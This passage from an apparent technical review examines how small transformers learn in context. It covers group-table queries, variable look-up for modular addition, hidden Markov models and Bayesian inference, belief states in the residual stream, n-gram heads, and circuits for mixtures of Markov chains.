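If neither letter in a query is the identity, neither can be the answer. In a group, xy = x implies that y is the identity, and xy = y implies that x is. The network uses this fact in two steps. First, one head in the last layer raises the probability of both letters in the query. The copying head performs the second step in addition to copying. It attends to earlier facts that show which letter is the identity and lowers that letter's probability. If g is the identity in the query gk, the first step raises the probability of g and k, and the second lowers that of g, leaving k as the answer.

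Todd and colleagues found the first step by applying principal component analysis to the output of the last attention layer. The first component separated queries that contain the identity from all others, regardless of the letters or the group. To test whether the network uses this direction, they added it to the activations on 5,000 queries without the identity. The network then answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time and gave those two letters nearly equal scores.

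They could also choose which of the query's two letters the network gave as its answer. For the query nk, they would insert a false fact such as np = p, which implies that n is the identity. With steering in the same direction, the network should then answer k. Across the 5,000 queries, this worked 96.1% of the time when the false fact pointed to the left letter and 79.6% when it pointed to the right one. Without steering, false facts of this kind usually led to wrong answers. Subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 97.0% of cases.

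These experiments are stronger evidence than the circles in the networks modulo 29, because the researchers could both produce and remove the behaviour by changing the activations. Nobody tested the circles that way. However, the lower rate for right-hand letters suggests that the network treats the two sides somewhat differently.

### Elimination as a difference of two sets

Closure-based cancellation needs a set of possible answers and a set of excluded ones. The network learns the first set by predicting the second letter of each product, which has little to do with answering queries. Training scored every token, including this second letter, which is random but always comes from the same group as the first, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over that group's letters. In one sequence with two groups, the network gave nearly equal scores to six letters after h and to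 four different letters after b. It reuses the same computation at the equals sign.

At least two heads in the last layer help build the second set. One mainly attends to the answers of facts that share the query's left letter, and another mainly attends to the answers of facts that share its right letter. Both lower the scores of the letters they attend to.

Since several heads contribute, patching one at a time would miss much of the mechanism. Todd and colleagues instead searched for a small subspace, a set of directions within the 1,024-dimensional output of the last attention layer, that carries the set of possible answers. If h is this output for one prompt and h′ the output for another, the intervention replaces h′ with

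W h + (I − W) h′,

where W projects onto the subspace and I leaves a vector unchanged. The part inside the subspace comes from the first prompt and the rest from the second.

Suppose the first prompt has the possible answers {a, b, c, d} and excludes a, b and c, so its answer is d. The second has the possible answers {a, c, d, f} and excludes a, c and d, so its answer is f. If the subspace carries only the possible answers, the patched network should combine {a, b, c, d} with the exclusions a, c and d, and output b. Neither prompt has b as its answer, so transferring a finished answer could not produce it.

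A 16-dimensional subspace, trained on 2,000 pairs of prompts, gave the expected answer 99.8% of the time. A second subspace of the same size worked nearly as well for the excluded letters, and neither could replace the other. The vocabulary size is also 16, which suggests one score per letter in each set. Linear probes on the first subspace support this, since they predicted whether each letter was among the possible answers with 91% to 96% accuracy.

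The researchers trained the subspaces to produce the results they were testing for. With enough freedom, such a search might find directions that control the output but that the network doesn't normally use. The same search failed at most other places in the network, however, which makes this less likely. When the training pairs included identity queries, the subspace for excluded letters also stayed at about 75% accuracy, and 99.9% of its errors involved an identity query. This supports the claim that the network solves those queries by a separate mechanism.

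### Copying first, associativity last

Todd and colleagues ran their targeted tests throughout training and found the same order across seeds and network sizes.

1. The network learns where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learns which letters belong together. At about the same time, it starts to favour the two query letters as answers, which gets it to about 50% on identity queries.
3. It learns verbatim copying in a sharp drop of the loss, followed by commutative copying.
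4. It improves gradually on identity and cancellation queries in parallel.
5. It begins to solve some associative problems.

The researchers suggest that identity recognition and cancellation improve together because both need a way to lower the scores of certain letters. The parts that raise scores have already formed by then. They also propose that these skills build on copying, but the order in which the skills appear isn't enough to show this. Copying solves about 80% of training queries, so a network would probably learn it early even if nothing else depended on it. Training on sequences without repeated or swapped facts would distinguish between the two explanations.

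Networks trained on sequences with a single group were the slowest to solve held-out queries. Those trained on sequences with as many groups as the 16 letters allow had a higher training loss but generalised faster and usually better. Copying is less often possible in these mixed sequences because the same 200 facts cover more tables.

Width mattered more than depth. A two-layer network reached 93.5% on held-out queries, while a four-layer network with a quarter of the usual width reached only 61%. On the equation modulo 29, however, two layers were clearly worse than four even at equal width.

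### When only some symbols are variables

Exoo and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 59 in a task where numbers keep their meaning and only the variables change meaning. For example, a sequence might contain the assignments c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by the query b + 19, whose answer is 36. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. The task uses twelve variables, and random padding between the assignments prevents the network from relying on fixed positions.

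This network learned addition first. Within about 5,000 training steps, it could add numbers that appeared directly in the query. Looking up variables came next, with a jump in accuracy between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The look-up works like an induction head whose result goes into a calculation:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 17 receives a tag for b. The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and receives tags for any variables among them.
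2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose tags match its own and collects their values.
3. The MLP adds the two values.

Since the same MLP handles both kinds of sum, the network only had to deliver the right numbers to a part that already worked.

During training, some variables appeared on only one side of the plus sign. Until a third phase, around steps 14,500 to 16,000, the network failed on one of these when it appeared on the other side. In a second run, the same late correction occurred for a different variable. After training, accuracy was 99.6% on variables in unseen positions and 99.4% on sums withheld from training in every form, whether written with numbers or variables.

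Exoo and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of how the two skills join. They assume that the addition MLP and the tagging in the first layer already work, and calculate how one step of gradient descent on sums with one variable changes the attention weights of the second layer. The main part of the change is

Σ uᵥ(uᵥ + p)ᵀ, summed over all variables v,

where uᵥ is the tag for variable v and p marks the position of the equals sign. The product uᵥuᵥᵀ gives a high attention score when two tags match, which is what the look-up needs. The term with p spreads some attention over all assigned numbers, and later training would have to reduce it. The result requires sequences much longer than the number of variables, whereas the trained network had 16 tokens and 12 variables. It is better evidence that such a step is possible than that it occurred in this network.

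The two studies found that the skills are learned in opposite orders, with look-up first in the group task and arithmetic first here. In both cases, the network first learns the skill that is useful on its own. Copying a repeated fact is enough to answer a query, and so is adding two numbers that are shown directly. Looking up the value of b doesn't lower the loss until the network can add.

### Rules about symbols or positions on a circle

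Todd and colleagues call their network's solutions symbolic, in contrast to the geometric solutions of networks whose symbols have fixed meanings. "Symbolic" here means that a rule depends on which letters match and where they appear, and would work the same way if every letter were replaced by another. The network still carries out these rules with vectors and directions, as the 16-dimensional subspaces show.

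When each symbol has a fixed meaning, the usual task is to complete one group's multiplication table after training on part of it. According to *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), earlier work found that networks represent the elements with Fourier features and multiply them using representation theory, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches the group operation. The details are disputed. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points to two research teams that differently interpreted networks trained on the same kind of non-commutative group. But both interpretations rely on each symbol standing for the same element throughout training.

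A network that solves 99% of its identity queries and 60% of its associative ones seems to have several separate rules instead of a single map of the group. The failures on associative problems are good evidence that the network doesn't use the facts in each prompt to place the letters on a circle. If it had the letters of a cyclic group in the right places, it could find any product by adding angles, and associative problems would be no harder than any others.

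A network can also combine the two kinds of solution. In Exoo and colleagues' network, the look-up treats variables as interchangeable labels, and the MLP adds their values using the familiar sines and cosines.

Success on new symbols does not establish that a network uses symbolic rules. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks trained on patterns such as ABA and ABB, where different symbols can fill the two roles. The researchers pushed the activations for an ABA sequence towards those for ABB and counted how often the prediction changed to match. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, the networks generalised but their predictions rarely changed, which suggests they had found some other solution. Larger vocabularies led to symbolic mechanisms sooner. With 50 or 100 symbols, the mechanisms appeared only after training had continued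 long past convergence.

Todd and colleagues found symbolic rules in transformers trained with a vocabulary of only 16 letters, without such prolonged training. How often symbols change roles may therefore matter more than how many symbols there are. One could test this by keeping the 16 letters, varying the number of different assignments in training from a handful to millions, and repeating the patching experiments at each setting.

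## Sequences produced by hidden states

In the group and modular tasks, the correct rule determines every answer, whereas a hidden Markov model produces its tokens partly by chance. It has a set of states hidden from the network, which receives only the tokens. At each step, the Markov model emits a token with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves at random to the next state.

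A simple example is a model with two states, 1 and 2, and two tokens, X and Y. State 1 emits X and state 2 emits Y, each with probability 0.8, and otherwise they emit the other token. After each token, the model stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its output has stretches that are mostly X and stretches that are mostly Y, but a single token isn't enough to determine the state.

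Such a source can hide its probabilities as well as its current state. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 stay fixed for the whole sequence, and if they differ between sequences, they are a hidden variable like the coefficients modulo 29. Evidence about a fixed variable accumulates, but the state can change during the sequence, so older tokens become less informative about the current state. In this example, even an endless run of X's never raises the probability that the next token comes from state 1 above about 0.87, because the source may have switched states since the last token.

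### Prompts as evidence about a shared concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses hidden Markov models to explain why a network trained on ordinary text can learn from a prompt. In one example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Short biographies in the training text typically go from name to nationality to occupation, and a network has to infer the kind of text to predict them well. Xie et al. call this hidden variable the concept. The same inference can work on a prompt, even though a biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

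GINC is a small artificial dataset in which each hidden state pairs an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality). There are ten entities and ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each of the 100 pairs. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property changes quickly. A concept is the set of probabilities for moving from one property to another. Training used five concepts and 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens, with one concept per document.

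A test prompt contains up to 64 examples from one concept, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The last token of each example is its answer, and a delimiter separates the examples.

The argument starts from the Bayesian predictor, with concepts as the hidden values. Let θ* be the prompt's concept and θ a wrong one. After n examples, the weight of θ relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n·r), where

r = (1/n) · log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)].

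If r converges to a negative number for every wrong concept, the weights of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially and the prediction comes from θ* alone.

The jumps between examples could spoil this. They are unlikely under any concept, but if they are less unlikely under θ than under θ*, they count as evidence for θ. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor still reaches the lowest possible error, given enough examples, if every wrong concept satisfies

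KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here k is the length of an example, and KLⱼ is the average evidence against θ from the example's j-th token, measured as a difference in log probability. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence that the start of an example and the delimiter can add.

Suppose each token contributes 0.5 and the right-hand side is 2. Three-token examples contribute 1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Five-token examples contribute 2.5, and in the long run each one cuts the relative weight of θ by a factor of at least e^0.5, or about 1.65. Longer examples help, even though each still has only one answer, because the left side grows with example length and the right side doesn't. Wrong concepts that fail the condition must make predictions similar to those of θ*, and under further assumptions the extra error still shrinks roughly as 1/k.

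The theorem assumes that the network reproduces the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training.

### What the GINC networks learned

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table shows results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

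| Network | 50 tokens in the vocabulary | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

With a small vocabulary, the same token stands for several hidden states, so the network has to infer the state as well as the concept. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did best because it resembles a hidden Markov model.

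They also report that the 16-layer transformer learned better from prompts than the 12-layer one, although both had the same loss on ordinary GINC text. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals overlap with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and the order reverses with 150. Such a gap would not be surprising, though. The Bayesian predictor gives any document at least a fifth of the probability that the right concept gives it, so not knowing the concept adds at most ln 5, or 1.61, to the loss over the whole document. Across 1,024 tokens, that is less than 0.002 per token. A network could therefore be several times worse than the ideal at identifying the concept with almost no effect on its average loss. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later bound of the same form, log(N)/τ for N components and a prompt of τ tokens.

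In-context learning failed if the training data contained only one concept or consisted of random transitions. It also failed if the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

Xie and colleagues tested their prediction that longer examples improve accuracy by running GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a text-completion test. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but is less than one percentage point.

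### Challenges to the Bayesian view

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. They describe task retrieval, since their networks identified one of five stored concepts and failed on new ones. Task retrieval cannot explain how other networks solved unseen equations modulo 29 or unseen regression tasks. Bayesian prediction over all possible tasks could explain this, but the training data would not explain why a network should predict that way. Yan and colleagues therefore use the Bayesian account for seen tasks and propose a separate mode of inference for unseen ones.

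Rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy of a four-layer GINC transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 is known to be similarly sensitive to order. The Bayesian predictor can also depend somewhat on the order, because the training distribution links each example to the one before it. Xie and colleagues scored only the network's top answer and did not compare its probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones, so it is unclear how much of the network's sensitivity the Bayesian predictor would share.

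A stricter test uses the martingale property, which applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with coin tosses. If a Bayesian learner gives heads a probability of 70%, its possible predictions after the next toss, weighted by how likely it considers each outcome, must also average 70%. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that researchers showed in 2024 that large language models violate this property, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. It also cites Dalal and Misra (2024), who consider in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning. A model that violates the property can't be doing exact Bayesian inference, but it could still approximate it, perhaps better on some tasks than others.

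### Belief states in the residual stream

Accuracy alone can't show whether a network keeps track of probabilities over hidden states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these probabilities in the activations. They trained each transformer on a single hidden Markov model, so the network could store the transition and emission probabilities in its weights and had to infer only the current state from the prompt.

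A belief state η is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states. When token x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1).

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and then moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In the two-state example, suppose the observer starts at 0.5 for each state and sees an X.

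1. Multiply each probability by the chance of X in that state: 0.5·0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5·0.2 = 0.1.
2. Rescale so that they add up to one: 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for a switch: state 1 now has probability 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.74, and state 2 has 0.26.

If a Y comes next, the probability of state 1 falls to 0.43. The same two tokens in the opposite order would give 0.57, so token counts alone don't determine the probability.

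The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Repeated updates spread these points out in a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream after the last layer to the belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

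Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however, because a network that computed only good next-token predictions might produce much the same picture. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, and with three states and three tokens, an observer can usually calculate the belief state from them.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. The two random bits are equally unpredictable, but an observer needs to know which one is coming next to predict the token after it. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could not read the belief states from any single layer, but they could from all layers together. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched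 the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence that the network keeps information about the future beyond the next token. Later positions can use that information through attention, but they can't read the last layer's output, so the network need not keep the information there.

Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates these probabilities, or change a belief state inside the network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit process without the linear form, so that form isn't inevitable.

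GINC fits into the same framework, because a mixture of hidden Markov models is one large hidden Markov model. Each of its 500 states combines a concept with one of the 100 pairs, and transitions never change the concept. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent belief states in such cases too, but the processes they studied had only three to five states. They suggest that a network needs about one residual-stream dimension per state to reach the lowest loss. Xie and colleagues' transformers had 768 dimensions, which would be enough for GINC, but a model of natural language would have to compress its belief state.

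The 2026 study by Yan and colleagues concerns the part that never changes. They found that the residual stream mixes task vectors with weights close to the Bayesian probabilities of the training tasks, as a later section explains. Their theory requires that someone who knows the task can predict the next token from a limited number of recent tokens. Sequences from a hidden Markov model generally don't meet this condition. The representation they describe broke down in another task that doesn't meet it, in which a hidden string of brackets is scattered among random tokens. Their result may therefore not apply to GINC.

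### Languages from random automata

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives transformers prompts of 10 to 20 strings, with a new finite automaton generating the strings in each prompt. A finite automaton is a set of states joined by labelled arrows, and it emits an arrow's label each time it follows that arrow. Each automaton has 4 to 12 states, with one to four equally likely arrows out of each. No two arrows out of a state share a label, so anyone who knew the automaton could track its state exactly. The hard part is inferring the automaton from the strings. None of the test automata appeared in training.

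There is no known efficient way to compute the Bayesian predictor for this task, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the networks with two standard methods. An n-gram model finds earlier occurrences of the most recent n − 1 symbols and counts which symbols followed them. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the hidden states and their probabilities by repeated refitting.

An eight-layer transformer with one head per layer developed what the researchers call an n-gram head, an extended induction head that matches more than one symbol:

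1. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the previous token, so every position receives the identities of the two tokens before it.
2. The head in layer 5 attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current two symbols. If the prompt has contained ABC and ABD and now ends in AB, the head attends to C and D.

The transformers' predictions also resembled those of n-gram models. The researchers measured total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer was 0.21 from a 3-gram model, 0.31 from Baum–Welch and 0.36 from the true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small trained network that received only n-gram frequencies. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model than to a 3-gram model.

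These results don't rule out that the transformer also tracks the automaton's state. A typical automaton has about 20 arrows and 11 labels, so the last two symbols usually leave only one or two possible states. Counting what followed those symbols is then nearly the same as counting what followed the state. The attention maps suggest that the transformer uses n-grams, since the layer 5 head did not seem to attend to tokens emitted from the same state after different symbols. But probes could predict whether two positions shared a state, and were more accurate for transformers than for other architectures. Akyürek and colleagues did not switch off the n-gram head to test how the network would perform without it.

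The researchers tested the usefulness of n-gram heads by building them into other networks. Transformers had clearly beaten the nine other architectures in the comparison, including the LSTM that did well on GINC. Attention may matter more here than on GINC because the network has to look up exact passages in the prompt, whereas it can store all five GINC concepts. With n-gram heads added, a recurrent architecture called RetNet nearly matched the transformer. Its distance from the true probabilities fell from 0.392 to 0.217, compared with 0.203 for the transformer.

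The heads also helped with natural text. Akyürek and colleagues replaced two layers of a 340-million-parameter transformer with n-gram heads and trained it on 7 billion tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.7% lower than that of an ordinary transformer of the same size. This suggests that n-gram matching is useful for natural text and that transformers of this size don't fully learn it on their own.

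### Learning how much each earlier position matters

An n-gram head can't help until the latest symbols have appeared earlier in the same order. With five symbols, there are 625 possible runs of four, so the last four symbols of a 64-token prompt have rarely appeared together before. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences with dependencies this long that a network can still predict, because most of the rule stays the same.

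At each step, the source picks one of the last m tokens, going back g places with probability λ_g. It then draws the next token from a table π, as if the picked token had been the latest one. The probability that token j comes next is therefore

λ₁·π(yₜ₋₁, j) + λ₂·π(yₜ₋₂, j) + … + λₘ·π(yₜ₋ₘ, j).

The table π is the same in all sequences, so the network can store it in its weights. The list λ is the hidden variable, and the experimenters draw a new one for every sequence. λ is continuous, but the position chosen at each step is a discrete hidden state. In the mixtures of Markov chains in the next section, the next token depends only on the latest one, and the whole table changes between sequences.

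The Bayesian predictor uses the average value of λ given the prompt. Computing this average exactly requires a sum over every possible series of choices, and there are 4⁶⁰ of them for m = 4 and 64 tokens. D'Angelo and Flammarion estimate the average by random sampling, and propose that transformers use one step of mirror descent as a shortcut. Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent for numbers that must stay positive and add up to one. It multiplies each number by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales them all. Small steps make sense for λ because changing it slightly changes the predictions only slightly, which is not true of coefficients modulo 29.

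The step starts with equal values of λ. For each token in the prompt, it computes the probability that each earlier position was the source. Suppose m = 2, and the table gives the token a probability of 0.6 after the latest token and 0.2 after the one before it. The two positions then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 of being the source. If these probabilities average 0.6 and 0.4 over the whole prompt, the estimates of λ are proportional to exp(0.6β) and exp(0.4β), where β sets the size of the step. With β = 5, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.27.

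D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that three attention layers with one head each can carry out this calculation exactly.

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the m tokens before it. The attention scores are the logarithms of entries in π, so the normalised attention weights are exactly the shares. The head stores the share for each distance in a separate slot.
2. In the second layer, the last position averages the stored shares over the prompt.
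3. In the third layer, the last position attends to the m most recent tokens, with the averages times β as scores. Its attention weights are the estimate of λ. The output matrix then applies π to the weighted mixture of tokens.

One step of mirror descent provably agrees with the Bayesian average to a first approximation when the evidence is weak. In long prompts, the one-step estimate falls short of the ideal. Running mirror descent to convergence doesn't fix this, because it finds the single most likely λ instead of the average. Stopping after a few steps works better.

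With five symbols and m = 3, 4 or 5, the trained three-layer networks predicted about as accurately as the construction for prompts of 64 to 1,984 tokens, and they fell short of the Bayesian predictor on long prompts in the same way. Their attention maps had the same layout as the construction's, and their first layer had learned a close approximation of π.

This agreement is more convincing than similar outputs alone, though D'Angelo and Flammarion report no interventions on the trained networks. They also chose a setup that suits the construction. They trained their main networks, which have no MLPs, using squared error on the last token only. The usual loss applies a softmax to the output, which would distort the mixture that the construction produces. An MLP could correct for that, but they leave networks with MLPs to later work.

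Five-layer networks predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent, and some runs did better on long prompts. D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that these networks carry out two steps, and they have no explicit construction for more than one step.

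## Mixtures of Markov chains: four strategies and their circuits

In a Markov chain, the states are the tokens, so the network reads every state and has to infer only the table of probabilities that produced the sequence. Here are two chains over the states A and B.

| Current state | Chain 1: next is A | Chain 1: next is B | Chain 2: next is A | Chain 2: next is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
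| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Chain 1 tends to stay in the same state and chain 2 tends to switch. In the long run, both spend half their time in each state, so neighbouring pairs distinguish them but counts of A's and B's don't. The hidden variable is which of K such chains produced the sequence.

### From fresh chains to a fixed list

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new Markov chain for every sequence. Each row of the chain's transition table was drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions over the next state, and most chains had two or three states. Two-layer transformers without MLPs learned to predict nearly as well as the Bayesian predictor, while one-layer transformers failed.

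These networks almost never trained on the same table twice, so they had no list of tasks to store, and the experiment couldn't show whether a network would use task retrieval or task inference when both were possible. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also criticises the study for assuming unlimited data and for not testing the effect of changing the distribution of chains. The second criticism is a little harsh, because Edelman and colleagues did train some networks on unusual distributions of chains and test them on the original one.

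*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) replaced the endless supply of chains with a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains. Each chain had ten states, and each training sequence was a new run of 512 states from a chain on the list. Training therefore reused the same chains but hardly ever repeated a sequence. The researchers could then test the networks on chains from the list and on new ones.

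In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) kept this design and worked out the circuits. They trained their main networks on 8 to 1,024 chains with sequences of 256 states. Each network has two layers, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

### Four strategies on one sequence

Park and colleagues describe four strategies, which combine two choices. A network can retrieve a stored chain or estimate a new one from the prompt, and in both cases it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states.

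Suppose training covered only chains 1 and 2, and the prompt is A B A B A A B B A. The current state is A, and the table shows the probability each strategy assigns to B as the next state.

| Strategy | Name in Park et al. | Name in Gibson et al. | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state estimation | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen | 0.45 |
| Pair estimation | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen | 0.67 |
| Single-state retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem | 0.50 |
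| Pair retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem | 0.90 |

Single-state estimation ignores the order of the states. With C possible states, it gives state j the probability

(nⱼ + 1) / (n + C),

where nⱼ is the number of times j occurs among the n states in the prompt. B occurs four times among nine states, so its probability is (4 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 0.45.

Pair estimation counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current state i:

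(mᵢⱼ + 1) / (mᵢ + C).

Here mᵢⱼ is the number of times j came straight after i, and mᵢ is the number of times any state came straight after i. The four earlier A's were followed by B, B, A and B, so the probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. The added 1 comes from assuming that all rows of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and it matters less as the prompt grows.

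The retrieval strategies weight each stored chain by how well it explains the prompt. Single-state retrieval gives chains 1 and 2 equal weight because they have the same long-run frequencies, so it averages 0.1 and 0.9 to get 0.50. This strategy is more useful for random ten-state chains, which usually have different long-run frequencies. Pair retrieval uses the prompt's six switches and two repeats. Each switch is nine times as likely under chain 2 and each repeat nine times as likely under chain 1, so chain 2 is 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely overall.

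For this task, pair retrieval is the memorising predictor defined at the beginning, and pair estimation is the generalising predictor. On an unseen chain whose true chance of switching is 0.7, pair estimation's prediction approaches 0.7 as the prompt grows, while pair retrieval assigns increasing probability to chain 2 and keeps predicting 0.9.

Retrieval has an advantage over estimation on seen chains because identifying a chain takes less evidence than estimating its probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors for 128 stored ten-state chains. Pair retrieval came close to its lowest loss after about 100 states, and single-state retrieval after about 1,000. Pair estimation needed about 10,000 states to become comparable to pair retrieval.

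### Matching outputs to a strategy

Gibson and colleagues compared each network with the four predictors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged it over all positions and gave equal weight to seen and unseen chains. The unseen chains are essential because, in a long sequence from a seen chain, a good estimate of the transition table is nearly the same as the retrieved table.

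Almost all the networks began with single-state estimation. With few chains in training, they moved on to single-state retrieval and then gradually to pair retrieval. With many chains, they switched abruptly to pair estimation. With intermediate numbers, they developed pair estimation but later replaced it with pair retrieval, another case of transient generalisation.

Park and colleagues had found the same four regions with two other tests. In the first, they shuffled the states in a prompt and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Shuffling preserves the frequencies of single states but not the frequencies of pairs. In the second, they compared the network's predictions on a new chain with the training list and with a second random list of the same length. If the network retrieves, its predictions should be closer to the training list. If it estimates, they should be about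 equally close to both.

A network near the border between two regions can resemble several strategies at once. Park and colleagues modelled its output as a weighted average of the four predictors, with weights chosen to fit its predictions on seen chains. A single prediction isn't enough to determine the weights, because a network that gave B a probability of 0.80 in the example could be mixing pair retrieval with either pair estimation or single-state retrieval. But when fitted over many sequences, the average matched the networks almost perfectly. The same weights also predicted how accuracy on unseen chains would rise and fall during training. Because the fit had used no unseen chains, this makes a coincidental match less likely, but it is still evidence only about outputs.

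The method becomes less informative when the strategies give similar predictions. With two states instead of ten, Park and colleagues found that pair estimation almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains in training, and they conclude that tables this small are easy to store. But a two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so 2,048 chains, spaced evenly on a grid, would be about 0.02 apart. A sequence of 512 states typically determines each probability only to within about 0.03. Retrieval from this list therefore gives almost the same predictions as estimation, and part of the result may come from the difficulty of telling the two strategies apart.

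### Matching attention and connections

Gibson and colleagues also measured the average share of first-layer attention that goes to the previous state. This share rises sharply when a network begins to use pairs. In the second layer, they measured the share of attention that goes to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. This share is high only in networks that use pair estimation. For each layer, they calculated the effective number of positions that a head attends to, which ranges from 1 for a single position to 256 for uniform attention over the whole sequence.

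The attention patterns alone don't distinguish single-state estimation from single-state retrieval, because in both cases the first layer averages over the whole prompt. The two strategies differ in what the MLPs do with that average, and finding this difference requires tracing the connections.

Gibson and colleagues counted 23 connections in the two-layer network, where a connection is one part's contribution to the input of a later part. They traced each circuit in several steps.

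1. They ran 512 sequences through the network and recorded the vector that passed along each connection.
2. They cut one connection at a time by replacing its vector with the average over the 512 sequences, so that it no longer carried information specific to one sequence.
3. They measured how far the network's predictions moved and kept the connections that mattered most.
4. They cut all the other connections at once to test whether the remaining circuit was enough, then tried adding and removing single connections.

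The last step is necessary because two connections may carry the same information. Cutting either one alone would then do little damage, and both would look unimportant. The researchers had to make small corrections to three of the four circuits at this stage.

In both single-state circuits, the first-layer head averages the prompt. For estimation, the first MLP turns this average into a prediction without using the current state. For retrieval, both MLPs combine the average with the current state to look up a stored table.

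### The statistical induction head

To estimate probabilities, a network must compute how often each state has followed the current one, using every earlier occurrence and not only the last. Edelman and colleagues call the circuit that does this a statistical induction head. It works as follows in the example prompt.

1. The first-layer head at each position attends to the previous state and writes it into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A".
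2. The second-layer head at the last position compares the current state, A, with these written records. It finds matches at positions 2, 4, 6 and 7.
3. The head averages the states at the matching positions, which are B, B, A and B. The result is three quarters B and one quarter A.

The exact average differs slightly from pair estimation, which gives B only two thirds because of the added 1 in the formula. The network also has to convert its output to log probabilities. Edelman and colleagues used networks with no MLP to do this, but they note that a linear approximation comes close to the ideal loss. The second MLP in Gibson and colleagues' networks can do the conversion.

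Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can compute the pair frequencies in this way, and found that the attention of a trained network matched their construction. Gibson and colleagues added causal evidence by cutting connections in trained networks, which showed that the networks depend on such a circuit. It differed from the textbook version in that most of the information the second-layer head used for matching and averaging came through the first MLP, which a statistical induction head doesn't need. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP may clean up or rearrange the pair before the second layer uses it.

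The circuit can extend to longer contexts. When each state depended on the two before it, Edelman and colleagues' networks with three heads per layer came close to the ideal predictor, while those with one head per layer did no better than pair estimation.

### Encode, average, decode

Networks that retrieve chains by their pairs also use the first-layer head to find the previous state, but their second-layer head does no matching. It spreads its attention over the whole prompt. Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit with two formulas:

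φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ),

where sᵢ is the state at position i and sₙ is the current state.

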